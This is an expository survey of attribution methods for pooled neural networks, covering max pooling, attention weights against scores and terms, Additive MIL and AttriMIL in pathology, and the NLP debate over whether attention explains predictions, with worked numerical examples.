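Many image networks also contain max pooling in their inner layers, so general explanation software needs a rule for passing credit back through a maximum. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components, including max layers, and chains them together to approximate the values for the whole network.

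Ancona and colleagues point out that Shapley values do not generally obey such a chain rule. For example, suppose two items score 2 and 1 and the head squares the maximum, so the output is 4. In the max layer, the items' Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. The head turns 2 into 4, so chaining doubles both values, to 3 and 1. But the squared output equals the maximum of 4 and 1, so the exact Shapley values are 3.5 and 0.5.

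In max layers, the software of Zhao and colleagues compares the output with the output for a reference input. It assigns any increase to the current winner and any decrease to the item that won in the reference. If all reference scores are zero, the items in the example bag get 6, 0, 0 and 0 instead of their exact Shapley values.

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, use a similar rule for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Their explainer first computes Shapley values for the pooled coordinates, then assigns each coordinate's whole value to the part of the graph that supplied the maximum. They argue that only this part contributes to the coordinate. That is true for the full graph, but not for smaller graphs without that part.

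The experiments do not settle which rule is better. On a max-pooled network, the explainer's overlap with the known correct parts was 0.33 on one dataset and 0.64 on another, while a general method that samples Shapley values reached 0.32 and 0.65. The comparison also converted the values into a selected set of nodes, which discards most of the information about how large the values were.

Ancona and colleagues avoid chaining Shapley values. For random subsets of the input features, they approximate the values entering each max layer as independent normal variables and estimate the mean and variance of their maximum. A feature's contribution is the difference between the network's expected output with and without it, so runners-up can receive credit. On a digit classifier with two max-pooling layers, the resulting scores were closer to sampled Shapley values than those from the faster methods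 that pass credit backwards.

Complex-valued networks need their own rule for max pooling because complex numbers have no natural order. *DeepCSHAP* (2024) explains that these networks usually select the number with the largest magnitude, and it provides a separate Shapley algorithm for that case.

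## Attention pooling: the weight, the score and their product

Attention pooling multiplies each item's score by a learned weight, so an explanation can show the weight, the score or their product. According to *xMIL* (2024), most studies of slide models show the weight. The three numbers can rank the items differently, and none of them measures the effect of removing an item.

### Four numbers for one item

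Let the output be

$$y = \sum_i a_i s_i ,$$

where the weights $a_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The term of item $i$ is $a_i s_i$. If the item leaves the bag, the remaining weights must again add up to one, so each of them grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$. The removal effect is therefore

$$R_i = y - \frac{y - a_i s_i}{1 - a_i} = \frac{a_i\,(s_i - y)}{1 - a_i} .$$

This assumes that the other items keep their scores and their raw attention numbers, which are the attention network's outputs before the division. This holds in the standard model because it computes each item's vector and raw number from that item alone, as *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) points out.

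Suppose the items scored 6, 3, 2 and 1 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The output is then 2.2.

| Score $s$ | Weight $a$ | Term $a \cdot s$ | Output without the item | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.78 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.29 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.80 |

The item with the highest weight has the smallest term, and removing it would raise the output. The other three items have equal terms, but removing the first lowers the output by 0.42 and removing the third raises it by 0.09.

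If $m_i$ is the output without the item, the removal effect simplifies to $a_i(s_i - m_i)$. The weight determines how strongly an item pulls the output toward its own score, and the direction of the pull depends on how that score compares with the rest of the bag. With equal weights, the formula gives the removal effects for mean pooling.

The weight is the gradient of the output with respect to the item's score. Raising the last item's score by 0.1 would therefore raise the output by 0.04, while the same change to the first item's score would raise it by only 0.01. If the item scores may contain errors, the highly weighted items are worth checking first. But changing a patch itself changes its vector, which can alter the weight as well as the score.

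*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the gradient with respect to an item's raw attention number. This gradient is $a_i(s_i - y)$, which gives 0.38, 0.16, −0.06 and −0.48 in the example. The removal effect is the gradient divided by $1 - a_i$, so the two are nearly equal on a slide with a thousand patches and no dominant weight.

As with mean pooling, the terms depend on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 2 from every score and adding 2 to the model's constant doesn't change any prediction or removal effect, but the terms become 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.4, so the last item now appears to count against the decision.

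### A weighted average of vectors

Ilse and colleagues introduced attention-based multiple instance learning for item vectors. The model combines the item vectors $h_i$ using weights $a_i$ to get $z = \sum_i a_i h_i$, and a head turns $z$ into the bag's probability. They wanted the accuracy of vector pooling while still being able to point to individual items. They made the weights add up to one so the result would not depend on the size of the bag.

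They also proposed a gated version of the attention network, because the tanh function in the original is nearly linear for inputs between −1 and 1. The raw attention number is then

$$r_i = w^\top \bigl(\tanh(V h_i) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_i)\bigr), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, sigm is the function that converts a logit into a probability, and training sets the additional matrix $U$.

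In a positive bag, high weights should ideally go to the positive items. The basic training procedure does not enforce this. It compares only the bag's prediction with the bag's label, so the network can put weight on any item that helps it get the label right. Ilse and colleagues acknowledged that the attention network does not produce item scores as an item classifier would, and called the weights a proxy for those scores.

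With a linear head, as in the networks that Ilse and colleagues tested, exact item scores and terms are available, so a proxy is unnecessary. Chraki and colleagues note that the item score is the logit the model would give a bag containing only that item, apart from any constant in the head. The score therefore matches the result of Early and colleagues' "Single" method.

### Four objections to reading weights as contributions

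Javed and colleagues raise four objections to using attention weights to explain a decision. One is that the weights are never negative, so a heat map shows evidence for a class and evidence against it in the same colour. In their example, a model may need to attend to benign tissue that looks like cancer in order to lower the cancer logit. A pathologist would then see a bright spot on healthy tissue.

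*Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern on Camelyon16, a collection of lymph-node slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer. The researchers trained a standard attention model and ranked the patches by weight and by the product of score and unnormalised weight. The relationship was U-shaped, with the highest weights on patches whose products were strongly positive or strongly negative. Some of this shape is expected, because a larger weight increases the product's magnitude whatever its sign. But a viewer could not tell from the weights alone whether a patch's product was positive or negative.

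Chraki and colleagues used bags of handwritten digits to measure how much the missing sign matters. A bag belonged to class 1 if it contained an 8, class 2 if it contained a 9, class 3 if it contained both, and class 0 otherwise. They knew which digits supported each label and which counted against it. Ranking digits by attention weight identified the supporting ones almost as well as running each digit through the model alone, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.868 compared with 0.879 (1 is a perfect ranking). They then averaged the results for supporting and opposing digits, treating a low weight as evidence of opposition. On this average, attention weights scored 0.531, compared with 0.877 for running each digit alone and 0.312 for random weights.

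The objection about classes is similar. A model that distinguishes three types of kidney cancer has one weight per patch, and a high weight could reflect evidence for any of them. Item scores can be separate for each class, but even a large term for the predicted class may not affect the choice. If a patch adds 2 to the logits of two competing classes, the difference between them stays the same. Chraki and colleagues therefore work with the difference. For classes $c$ and $k$, the sensitivity to an item's raw attention number is

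$$a_i\bigl[(s_{c,i} - s_{k,i}) - (y_c - y_k)\bigr] ,$$

so more attention to an item favours class $c$ over class $k$ only if the item prefers $c$ by more than the bag as a whole does.

Javed and colleagues also object that a patch's weight doesn't always reflect its importance. They first describe a high weight as necessary but not sufficient for crediting a patch with the prediction, then add that patches with low weights can be important too, which would mean a high weight isn't necessary. The table supports the second statement, since the item with a weight of 0.1 has the largest positive removal effect. Both Javed and colleagues and *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) attribute the importance of low-weight patches to non-linear layers, but the example has no such layers, and a high score is enough to make a low-weight item important.

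Only the objection about interactions requires a non-linear head. Two tumour patches with moderate weights may together provide strong evidence that neither provides alone. With the multiplying head from the toy case, three patches with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give a pooled vector of (0.2, 0.2) and an output of 0.04. Dropping either of the first two patches reduces the output to 0, while dropping the third raises it to 0.25. The patch with the highest weight therefore lowers the output, and the other two are both needed for any output at all. Running the patches one at a time would not reveal this either, because each scores 0 alone.

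Attention weights add up to one even on healthy slides, where there is nothing to find, and the usual rescaling gives the highest-weighted patch on every slide a value of 1. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) compared attention heat maps from a standard model with patch probabilities derived from the same model, using regions from five Camelyon16 slides. On the tumour-free slides, the attention maps always contained strong false-positive regions, but the derived probabilities marked most of these regions as negative.

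*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods across several kinds of slide model and task. Running the model on each patch alone was among the methods that consistently did better than attention weights.

### Additive MIL: moving the sum

The remedy that Javed and colleagues propose, Additive MIL, changes the order of two operations. Write $p$ for the predictor, a small non-linear network that serves as the head. The standard model and the additive model compute

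$$p\Bigl(\sum_i a_i h_i\Bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i p(a_i h_i) .$$

The standard and additive models both multiply each patch's vector by its attention weight. The standard model then adds the weighted vectors and applies the predictor once, to the sum. The additive model applies the predictor to each weighted vector, which gives every patch one number per class. It then adds these numbers across patches to get the class logits. A positive number raises the logit for its class and a negative number lowers it, so the explanation shows which classes each patch counts for or against.

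The predictor takes the weighted vector $a_i h_i$ as input, so the contribution $p(a_i h_i)$ is generally not the weight times a score. If the predictor has constant terms, even a patch with zero weight contributes $p(0)$, and the total of these constant contributions grows with the number of patches. If the predictor is linear and has no constant term, each contribution is the weight times the score, $a_i s_i$.

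Javed and colleagues pass each contribution through a sigmoid and draw one heat map per class. Values above 0.5 support the class, and values below 0.5 count against it. The sigmoid preserves each contribution's sign but distorts its size. Contributions of 3 and 6 become 0.95 and 0.998 and look almost the same, although the second adds twice as much to the logit.

The additive maps helped to explain errors. In one case, the model mistook one type of kidney cancer for another, and the map for the wrong class highlighted adrenal gland, a tissue that was rare in the data. The attention map highlighted the same region but did not show which class it supported. On a benign lymph-node slide that the model classified as malignant, the additive map highlighted germinal centres, a normal part of a lymph node. Javed and colleagues found the same pattern behind several other false positives.

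They tested the change on three kinds of model, including TransMIL, in which patches exchange information before pooling. The table compares each model's standard and additive versions.

| Slides | Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, additive | AUC, standard | AUC, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 | Mean pooling | 0.751 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.687 |
| Camelyon16 | Attention | 0.773 | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.846 |
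| Camelyon16 | TransMIL | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.775 | 0.844 |
| Lung cancer types | Mean pooling | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| Lung cancer types | Attention | 0.883 | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Lung cancer types | TransMIL | 0.878 | 0.895 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Kidney cancer types | Mean pooling | 0.918 | 0.902 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| Kidney cancer types | Attention | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| Kidney cancer types | TransMIL | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.986 |

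The additive form's largest gain in accuracy, for attention on Camelyon16, was about seven of the 129 test slides, and the paper does not report how much results varied between training runs. Javed and colleagues suggest that the additive form reduces overfitting. Chraki and colleagues found no such gain when they compared the models using a newer encoder trained on pathology images. On Camelyon16, the AUC was 0.982 for the additive model and 0.987 for standard attention. On lung cancer types, it was 0.946 for the additive model and 0.976 for standard attention, although the additive model's results varied considerably between training runs. The additive model was also weaker on their synthetic tasks that depend on combinations of items.

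To test whether the maps locate cancer, Javed and colleagues had a pathologist outline the tumours in the Camelyon16 test slides. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.42 for the additive contributions and 0.36 for the attention weights. At the best threshold for each map, the F1 scores were 0.47 and 0.43. Both maps came from the same trained model, so differences in accuracy between models cannot explain the gap, but the comparison also does not show how well attention weights locate tumours in a standard model. Chraki and colleagues found that attention weights in a standard model reached an area of 0.93 on Camelyon16. The two results may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that the encoder matters more for finding tumours than the choice between weights and contributions.

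Javed and colleagues also plotted each class logit for the kidney slides against the sum of the patch contributions, which gave a straight line, and against the median attention score of the top 10% of patches, which showed no relationship. This experiment is less informative than it looks, because the straight line follows from the definition of the model, and an attention score that is the same for every class is unlikely to correlate with three different logits.

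The contributions add up exactly to the logits of a bag, but in these experiments each bag held only some of a slide's patches. The 966 kidney slides produced about 16,000 bags, or roughly 17 per slide, and each slide's diagnosis was the majority vote of its bags. A patch's contribution therefore describes its part in one bag's vote. It also depends on which other patches were in the bag, because a bag's patches share its total attention weight.

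### When the contributions are Shapley values

Javed and colleagues state as a theorem that each patch's score in Additive MIL is proportional to its Shapley value. Whether this is true depends on what happens to the attention weights when patches are missing.

Suppose the weights stay at the values they had for the full bag. The output for a set $S$ of patches is then

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} p(a_i h_i) .$$

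Each summand is a fixed number, so this is ordinary sum pooling, and each patch's Shapley value equals its contribution. The theorem holds for this removal game, in which removing a patch drops its summand but keeps its term in the denominator of every weight.

If the model actually runs on the smaller bag, it divides by a smaller total:

$$a_i^S = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}} .$$

Dropping a patch then changes all the other terms. In the running example, with a linear predictor, dropping the item scored 6 raises them from 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.67, 0.67 and 0.44. The last column of the table comes from working through all the subsets, counting an empty bag as zero.

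| Item score | Shapley value, weights kept | Shapley value, weights recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.72 |

Both columns add up to 2.2, but they are not proportional. The first three patches have the same contribution of 0.6 but very different Shapley values, and the last patch's Shapley value has the opposite sign to its contribution. A different value for the empty bag would shift every Shapley value by the same amount, so it could not make the first three equal. The theorem is therefore false as a statement about dropping patches.

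The discrepancy persists on large slides. Suppose 1,000 patches each have a weight of 0.001 and the output is 2. A patch scored 1 has a term of 0.001, but dropping it raises the output by about 0.001. Each of the other 999 terms grows by only about 0.1%, but their combined increase is about 0.002, which is more than the 0.001 lost.

Replacing a patch's vector with zeros doesn't reproduce the game with fixed weights either. In the attention formula of Ilse and colleagues, a zero vector has a raw attention score of 0 and thus an unnormalised weight of 1, so it still reduces the other patches' normalised weights. To match the theorem, the patch's summand would have to be deleted after the model had computed all the weights. In the additive version of TransMIL, the deletion would also have to come after the patches had exchanged information.

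The theorem would also hold for dropping patches if each weight depended only on its own patch, for example if a sigmoid set each weight between 0 and 1 without normalizing across patches. The model would then be a true sum, and its output could grow with the number of patches. Without such a change, the additive contributions are still the exact terms the model adds to get a bag's logit, but the model must be run again to find out what it would predict without a suspicious region.

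### Comparing items across bags

Dividing by a total also dilutes the terms on larger slides, as with mean pooling, which makes them hard to compare between slides. AttriMIL, the method of Cai and colleagues, leaves out the division when it scores an item. Its attribute score is

$$e^{r_i} s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the output of a linear head for the item's vector, without the head's constant. Both factors depend on the item alone, provided that the encoder treats patches separately. To classify the slide, the model adds up the attribute scores, divides by the total of the unnormalised weights, and adds the constant.

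If the unnormalised weights in the running example are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the attribute scores are 6, 6, 6 and 4. Their sum, 22, divided by the total weight of 10 gives the output of 2.2. Moving the first item to a slide whose unnormalised weights total 100 leaves its attribute score at 6 but reduces its term from 0.6 to 0.06. The attribute score is comparable between slides because it leaves out how much influence the item has on its own slide. Cai and colleagues describe it as measuring an item's contribution to the bag's prediction, but it differs from that contribution by a factor equal to the slide's total weight, which varies between slides.

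Items with equal attribute scores may not provide equal evidence. The items with plain scores of 6 and 2 both have an attribute score of 6, the first because its plain score is high and the second because its weight is larger. The plain score $s_i$ distinguishes them and is also comparable across slides. On Camelyon16, however, the attribute score located tumour patches better than either the plain score or the attention weight, so it may be more useful for finding regions to inspect.

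The scale of an attribute score has no absolute meaning. Adding the same constant to every raw attention number multiplies all attribute scores by the same factor without changing any prediction. Two models that classify every slide identically can therefore have attribute scores that differ tenfold, and a threshold chosen for one would not suit the other.

Cai and colleagues use zero as the boundary between positive and negative items. This avoids the problem because multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign. But the head's constant can still make the sign misleading. If the constant is −1, an item scored 0.5 has a positive attribute score, although a bag containing only that item would have an output of −0.5. AttriMIL adds a training penalty that pushes the highest attribute score above zero on positive slides and below zero on negative ones. This links zero to the slide labels,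 but only through the top-scoring patches.

AttriMIL classified slides better than the standard attention model, with an AUC of 0.939 against 0.888 on Camelyon16. The attribute score only rewrites the same calculation and changes no prediction, so the gain must come from what Cai and colleagues added to it: an adapted encoder, the penalty on the top scores, and another penalty that encourages neighbouring patches to have similar scores. In a separate test, the two penalties together raised the AUC from 0.862 to 0.913.

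## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

The argument about attention weights began in language processing, three years before Javed and colleagues raised their objections about slides. The text classifiers also used attention pooling, with a linear head, and differed from the slide models mainly in their encoder. Most used a recurrent network that read the text token by token in both directions, so every token's vector contained information from the whole text.

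### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights are faithful explanations, meaning that they show why a model made its prediction. If so, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on seven datasets for binary text classification, two for question answering, and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

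"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the tokens in each text by attention weight, by gradient size and by absolute removal effect (also called the leave-one-out effect). It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On the classification tasks, the average correlation between weights and gradients was mostly between 0.35 and 0.47, but it was only about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. The correlation between weights and removal effects ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

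Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant tokens could add noise to such rankings. But noise alone would not explain why gradients and leave-one-out effects generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the weights.

With a simpler encoder that processed each token separately, the correlation between weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Part of this agreement comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the weights fixed, so when the encoder does not mix information between tokens, each token's gradient contains its weight as a factor.

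Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. They randomly shuffled the weights 100 times for each input, which often barely affected the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69, and the search often found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

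Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few tokens strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from them changed the prediction.

### Erasing items at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. To erase an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one, without rerunning the encoder. This is the dropping convention, which gives the removal effects derived for attention pooling.

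The classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. In one design, the last attention layer pooled sentences. Erasing the highest-weighted sentence nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, but often only slightly more, even when their weights differed by 0.4. In 84% to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. Redundancy can explain part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

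Serrano and Smith therefore erased items in ranked order until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared rankings by weight, by gradient (how fast the predicted class's probability rises with the item's weight), and by the product of the two.

These are close relatives of the weight, the score and the term. Because the final layer is linear, the gradient for item $i$ and predicted class $c$ works out as

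$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_i} = p_c \Bigl(s_{c,i} - \sum_k p_k\, s_{k,i}\Bigr),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $s_{k,i}$ is the item's score for that class. The factor $p_c$ is the same for all items, so the gradient ranks them by how much their score for the predicted class exceeds their average score over all classes. The product ranks them by the corresponding term.

In all 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient needed fewer erasures than ranking by weight at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In ten of them, it needed fewer for more than half of the test documents. Ranking by the product of the two often needed slightly fewer still. In models without an encoder, ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient or better, but the product still often needed fewer erasures.

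The encoder also affected how many erasures it took to change the decision. In recurrent models that pooled hundreds of tokens, the decision often changed only after a large fraction of the tokens had been erased. It changed much earlier when each token's vector could draw on only two neighbours on each side, and earlier still without an encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors. If so, the weight on the vector at a word's position does not measure the importance of that word alone.

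### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text separately and inserted them by hand, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that such weights are bound to exist when a two-class model reduces a long text to a single number.

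The running example shows why. The scores 6, 3, 2 and 1 give an output of 2.2 with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but also with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, or 0.24, 0, 0 and 0.76. In a film review of 179 tokens, the average length in one dataset, 178 weights can vary freely as long as all the weights sum to 1 and none is negative. Keeping the output the same adds only one more equation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They retrained each model with equal attention weights and compared F1 scores. On two news datasets, one of them the hockey and baseball posts, the score fell by less than 0.01. They excluded both datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts.

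They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences but varied considerably for patients without diabetes, so large differences between original and alternative weights are less surprising for those patients.

For a fairer version of the alternative weights, they trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions while using different weights. Its training loss for each text was

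$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD measures the difference between their predicted probabilities, KL measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. The table gives the best F1 score of a second model whose weights differed from the original's by an average divergence of at least 0.4.

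| Dataset | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, second model | Divergence of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Very different weights can therefore come from a working model, which supports Jain and Wallace. Pushing the weights further apart reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. On full film reviews, the F1 score was still 0.888 at a divergence of 0.691, which is almost the maximum. On the diabetes records, the score fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, which is lower than the score with equal weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training on question answering and sentence inference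 and could not obtain different weights on those tasks.

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the attention weights to a simple network that processed each token without its context. On full film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task.

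But the test is a poor measure of faithfulness. The second model may have moved the evidence from "waste" into the vector at "was" and put its attention weight there. Its weights would then correctly show which vectors it used, but they would worsen the predictions of a network that receives only the word "was" at that position.

### What each side meant by an explanation

Jain and Wallace treat a heat map as a claim that the highlighted tokens are responsible for the output. In their view, if two very different heat maps are compatible with the same output, neither can be presented as the reason for it. Serrano and Smith also wanted the true reasons for a decision, but they judged a ranking by whether its top items form a small set that the decision depends on.

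Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, which are convincing but may not describe how the model reached its decision. A plausible explanation does not become worthless because another one exists. They agreed that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious. Plausibility has to be tested on people, and neither side did this. An auditor needs a faithful explanation, because a plausible heat map can hide a model's reliance on something else.

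### Adding the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, extended the discussion to transformers, which apply attention in every layer. Each attention unit updates the vector of token $i$ with a weighted sum over all tokens:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the matrices $W^V$ and $W^O$ and the vector $b^V$ are learned parameters. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole summand, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector $f(x_j)$ of length 0.1 has a summand of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 has a summand of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

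They applied this to BERT, a widely used language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. This is because the separator's large weights tended to go with short vectors, which kept the summands small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

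BERT also discounted common words through the vectors rather than the attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while a word's weight was almost unrelated to its frequency.

In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest summand. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for summand lengths.

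This answers the part of the objection that concerns large weights with little effect. It also helps explain why some changes to the weights barely change the output, since moving weight between very short vectors has little effect. But a length has no sign, so it doesn't show when two long summands pointing in opposite directions cancel. A long vector also may not affect the decision. If a linear head uses only the first coordinate, the vector (0, 5) contributes nothing to the logit, while the shorter vector (1, 0) does. The term $a_i s_i$ is therefore more informative in the last pooling layer before a linear head. The length is useful in earlier layers, where items do not yet have a score for each class.

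### Attention flow and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, asked whether attention weights could inherit the guarantees of Shapley values. They state that attention weights cannot be the Shapley values of any game if some tokens receive more attention than others. Their proof takes the total attention as the payoff and recomputes the weights for every set of tokens. Each token's outgoing weights sum to 1, so adding a token raises the total by exactly 1, however much attention that token receives.

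The claim depends on recomputing the weights for each subset of the text. If the weights stay at their values for the full text, the payoff $v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i$ is a sum, and each weight is its own Shapley value. The theorem about Additive MIL had the same issue. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar claim about leave-one-out effects, but sum pooling is a counterexample because its leave-one-out effects equal its Shapley values.

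Their positive result concerns attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 for tracing attention through several layers. It treats a transformer as a network of pipes, where each token in each layer is a junction and each attention weight is the capacity of a pipe between two junctions. An algorithm finds the largest total flow through the network, and a token's flow is used as its importance score.

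Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that these flows are Shapley values for tokens in the same layer if the payoff of a set is the total flow through its tokens. They compute the flow once, for the full network, so the payoff is again a sum of fixed numbers. Any numbers assigned to the tokens would be Shapley values if the payoff of a set were defined as their sum. The payoff also depends only on the attention weights, so reversing the sign of every weight in the model's final linear layer would reverse its logits but leave the flows unchanged.

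Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a further problem: the largest flow can often be achieved in more than one way. Suppose the output gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two junctions, and each junction gives 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to the second. Each junction can pass on only 0.5, so the largest total flow is 1. The second token can supply anything from 0 to 0.4 of the flow through each junction, and the first token supplies the rest. The first token's total flow can therefore be anything from 0.2 to 1.

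Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network in two equivalent ways, with the edges running in opposite directions. The total flow was the same, but the tokens' shares of it differed for every sentence they tried. They concluded that the 2021 attributions are not well defined. More precisely, each solution gives the Shapley values of its own payoff, but the original method does not specify which solution to use.

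Their remedy adds a penalty that grows as any flow approaches zero or its pipe's capacity, which leaves exactly one best solution and so makes the attributions unique. Their proof that the new flows are Shapley values still treats the payoff as a sum of fixed flows, so it doesn't connect the flows to the prediction.

Including information about the output helped more. One version set each capacity to the attention weight times the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keeping only positive products. Each method was tested by masking its highest-ranked tokens and measuring the average drop in the predicted class's probability. On film reviews, the drop was 0.33 for raw weights, 0.31 for flows based on weights and 0.50 for flows that included gradients. On the other four datasets, flows based on weights beat raw weights by 0.02 to 0.05, and including gradients added another 0.03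 to 0.06.

### Training attention by intervention

*SCALE* (2026), a paper on explaining cancer diagnoses from slides, still treats attention weights as a measure of each tile's relative contribution to the prediction. Other recent work tries to make that interpretation more accurate by changing how models are trained.

Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, compare the output under the learned weights $a$ with the output under random weights $\tilde{a}$, and train the difference between the two outputs to predict the correct label. For attention pooling with a linear head, the difference is

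$$\sum_i (a_i - \tilde{a}_i)\, s_i .$$

It is zero if all items have the same score, because the weights then make no difference. The training therefore discourages the situation Jain and Wallace found, in which shuffling the weights barely changes the output.

*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tissue slides. Removing the patches with the highest weights reduced confidence more in its model, CIA-MIL, than in a standard attention model. CIA-MIL had a higher AUC than the standard model for predicting a mutation in lung cancer (0.775 against 0.740) but a lower one for distinguishing types of lung cancer (0.965 against 0.976). These differences were about the same size as the variation between runs.

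CAR-MIL, the later model by Chraki and colleagues, replaces the random weights with learned ones. A second attention network shares the encoder and head with the main one. Training keeps the second network's raw attention numbers close to the main network's but pushes its output away from the correct class. Patches that get more weight in the second network than in the main one should then be evidence against that class.

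On the bags of digits described earlier, this largely solved the problem of the missing sign. The average result for supporting and opposing digits rose from 0.531 with standard attention to 0.897. The two models scored the same on supporting digits alone, so the gain came from the second set of weights for the opposing digits. On a harder task, where a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, the main weights also improved, from 0.769 to 0.857.

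The evidence on slides is weaker. When Chraki and colleagues removed patches in order of importance, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, but the standard model's did not. However, they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two sets of weights and the standard model's by a single set, so the result could come from better training or from a better ranking. The second map also depends on the distance measure used in training. On one breast-tissue dataset, its correlation with the main map was −0.67 with one measure, while with another it averaged 0.20 and varied widely.

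### Which objections remain when the score is included

Several of the objections apply only to reading the weight without the score. The heat map leaves out the score that each weight multiplies, so large weights can have little effect, weights may agree only weakly with removal effects, and they don't show whether an item raises or lowers the output. If the head is linear and the encoder processes items separately, the weights and scores together give every removal effect exactly, without special training.

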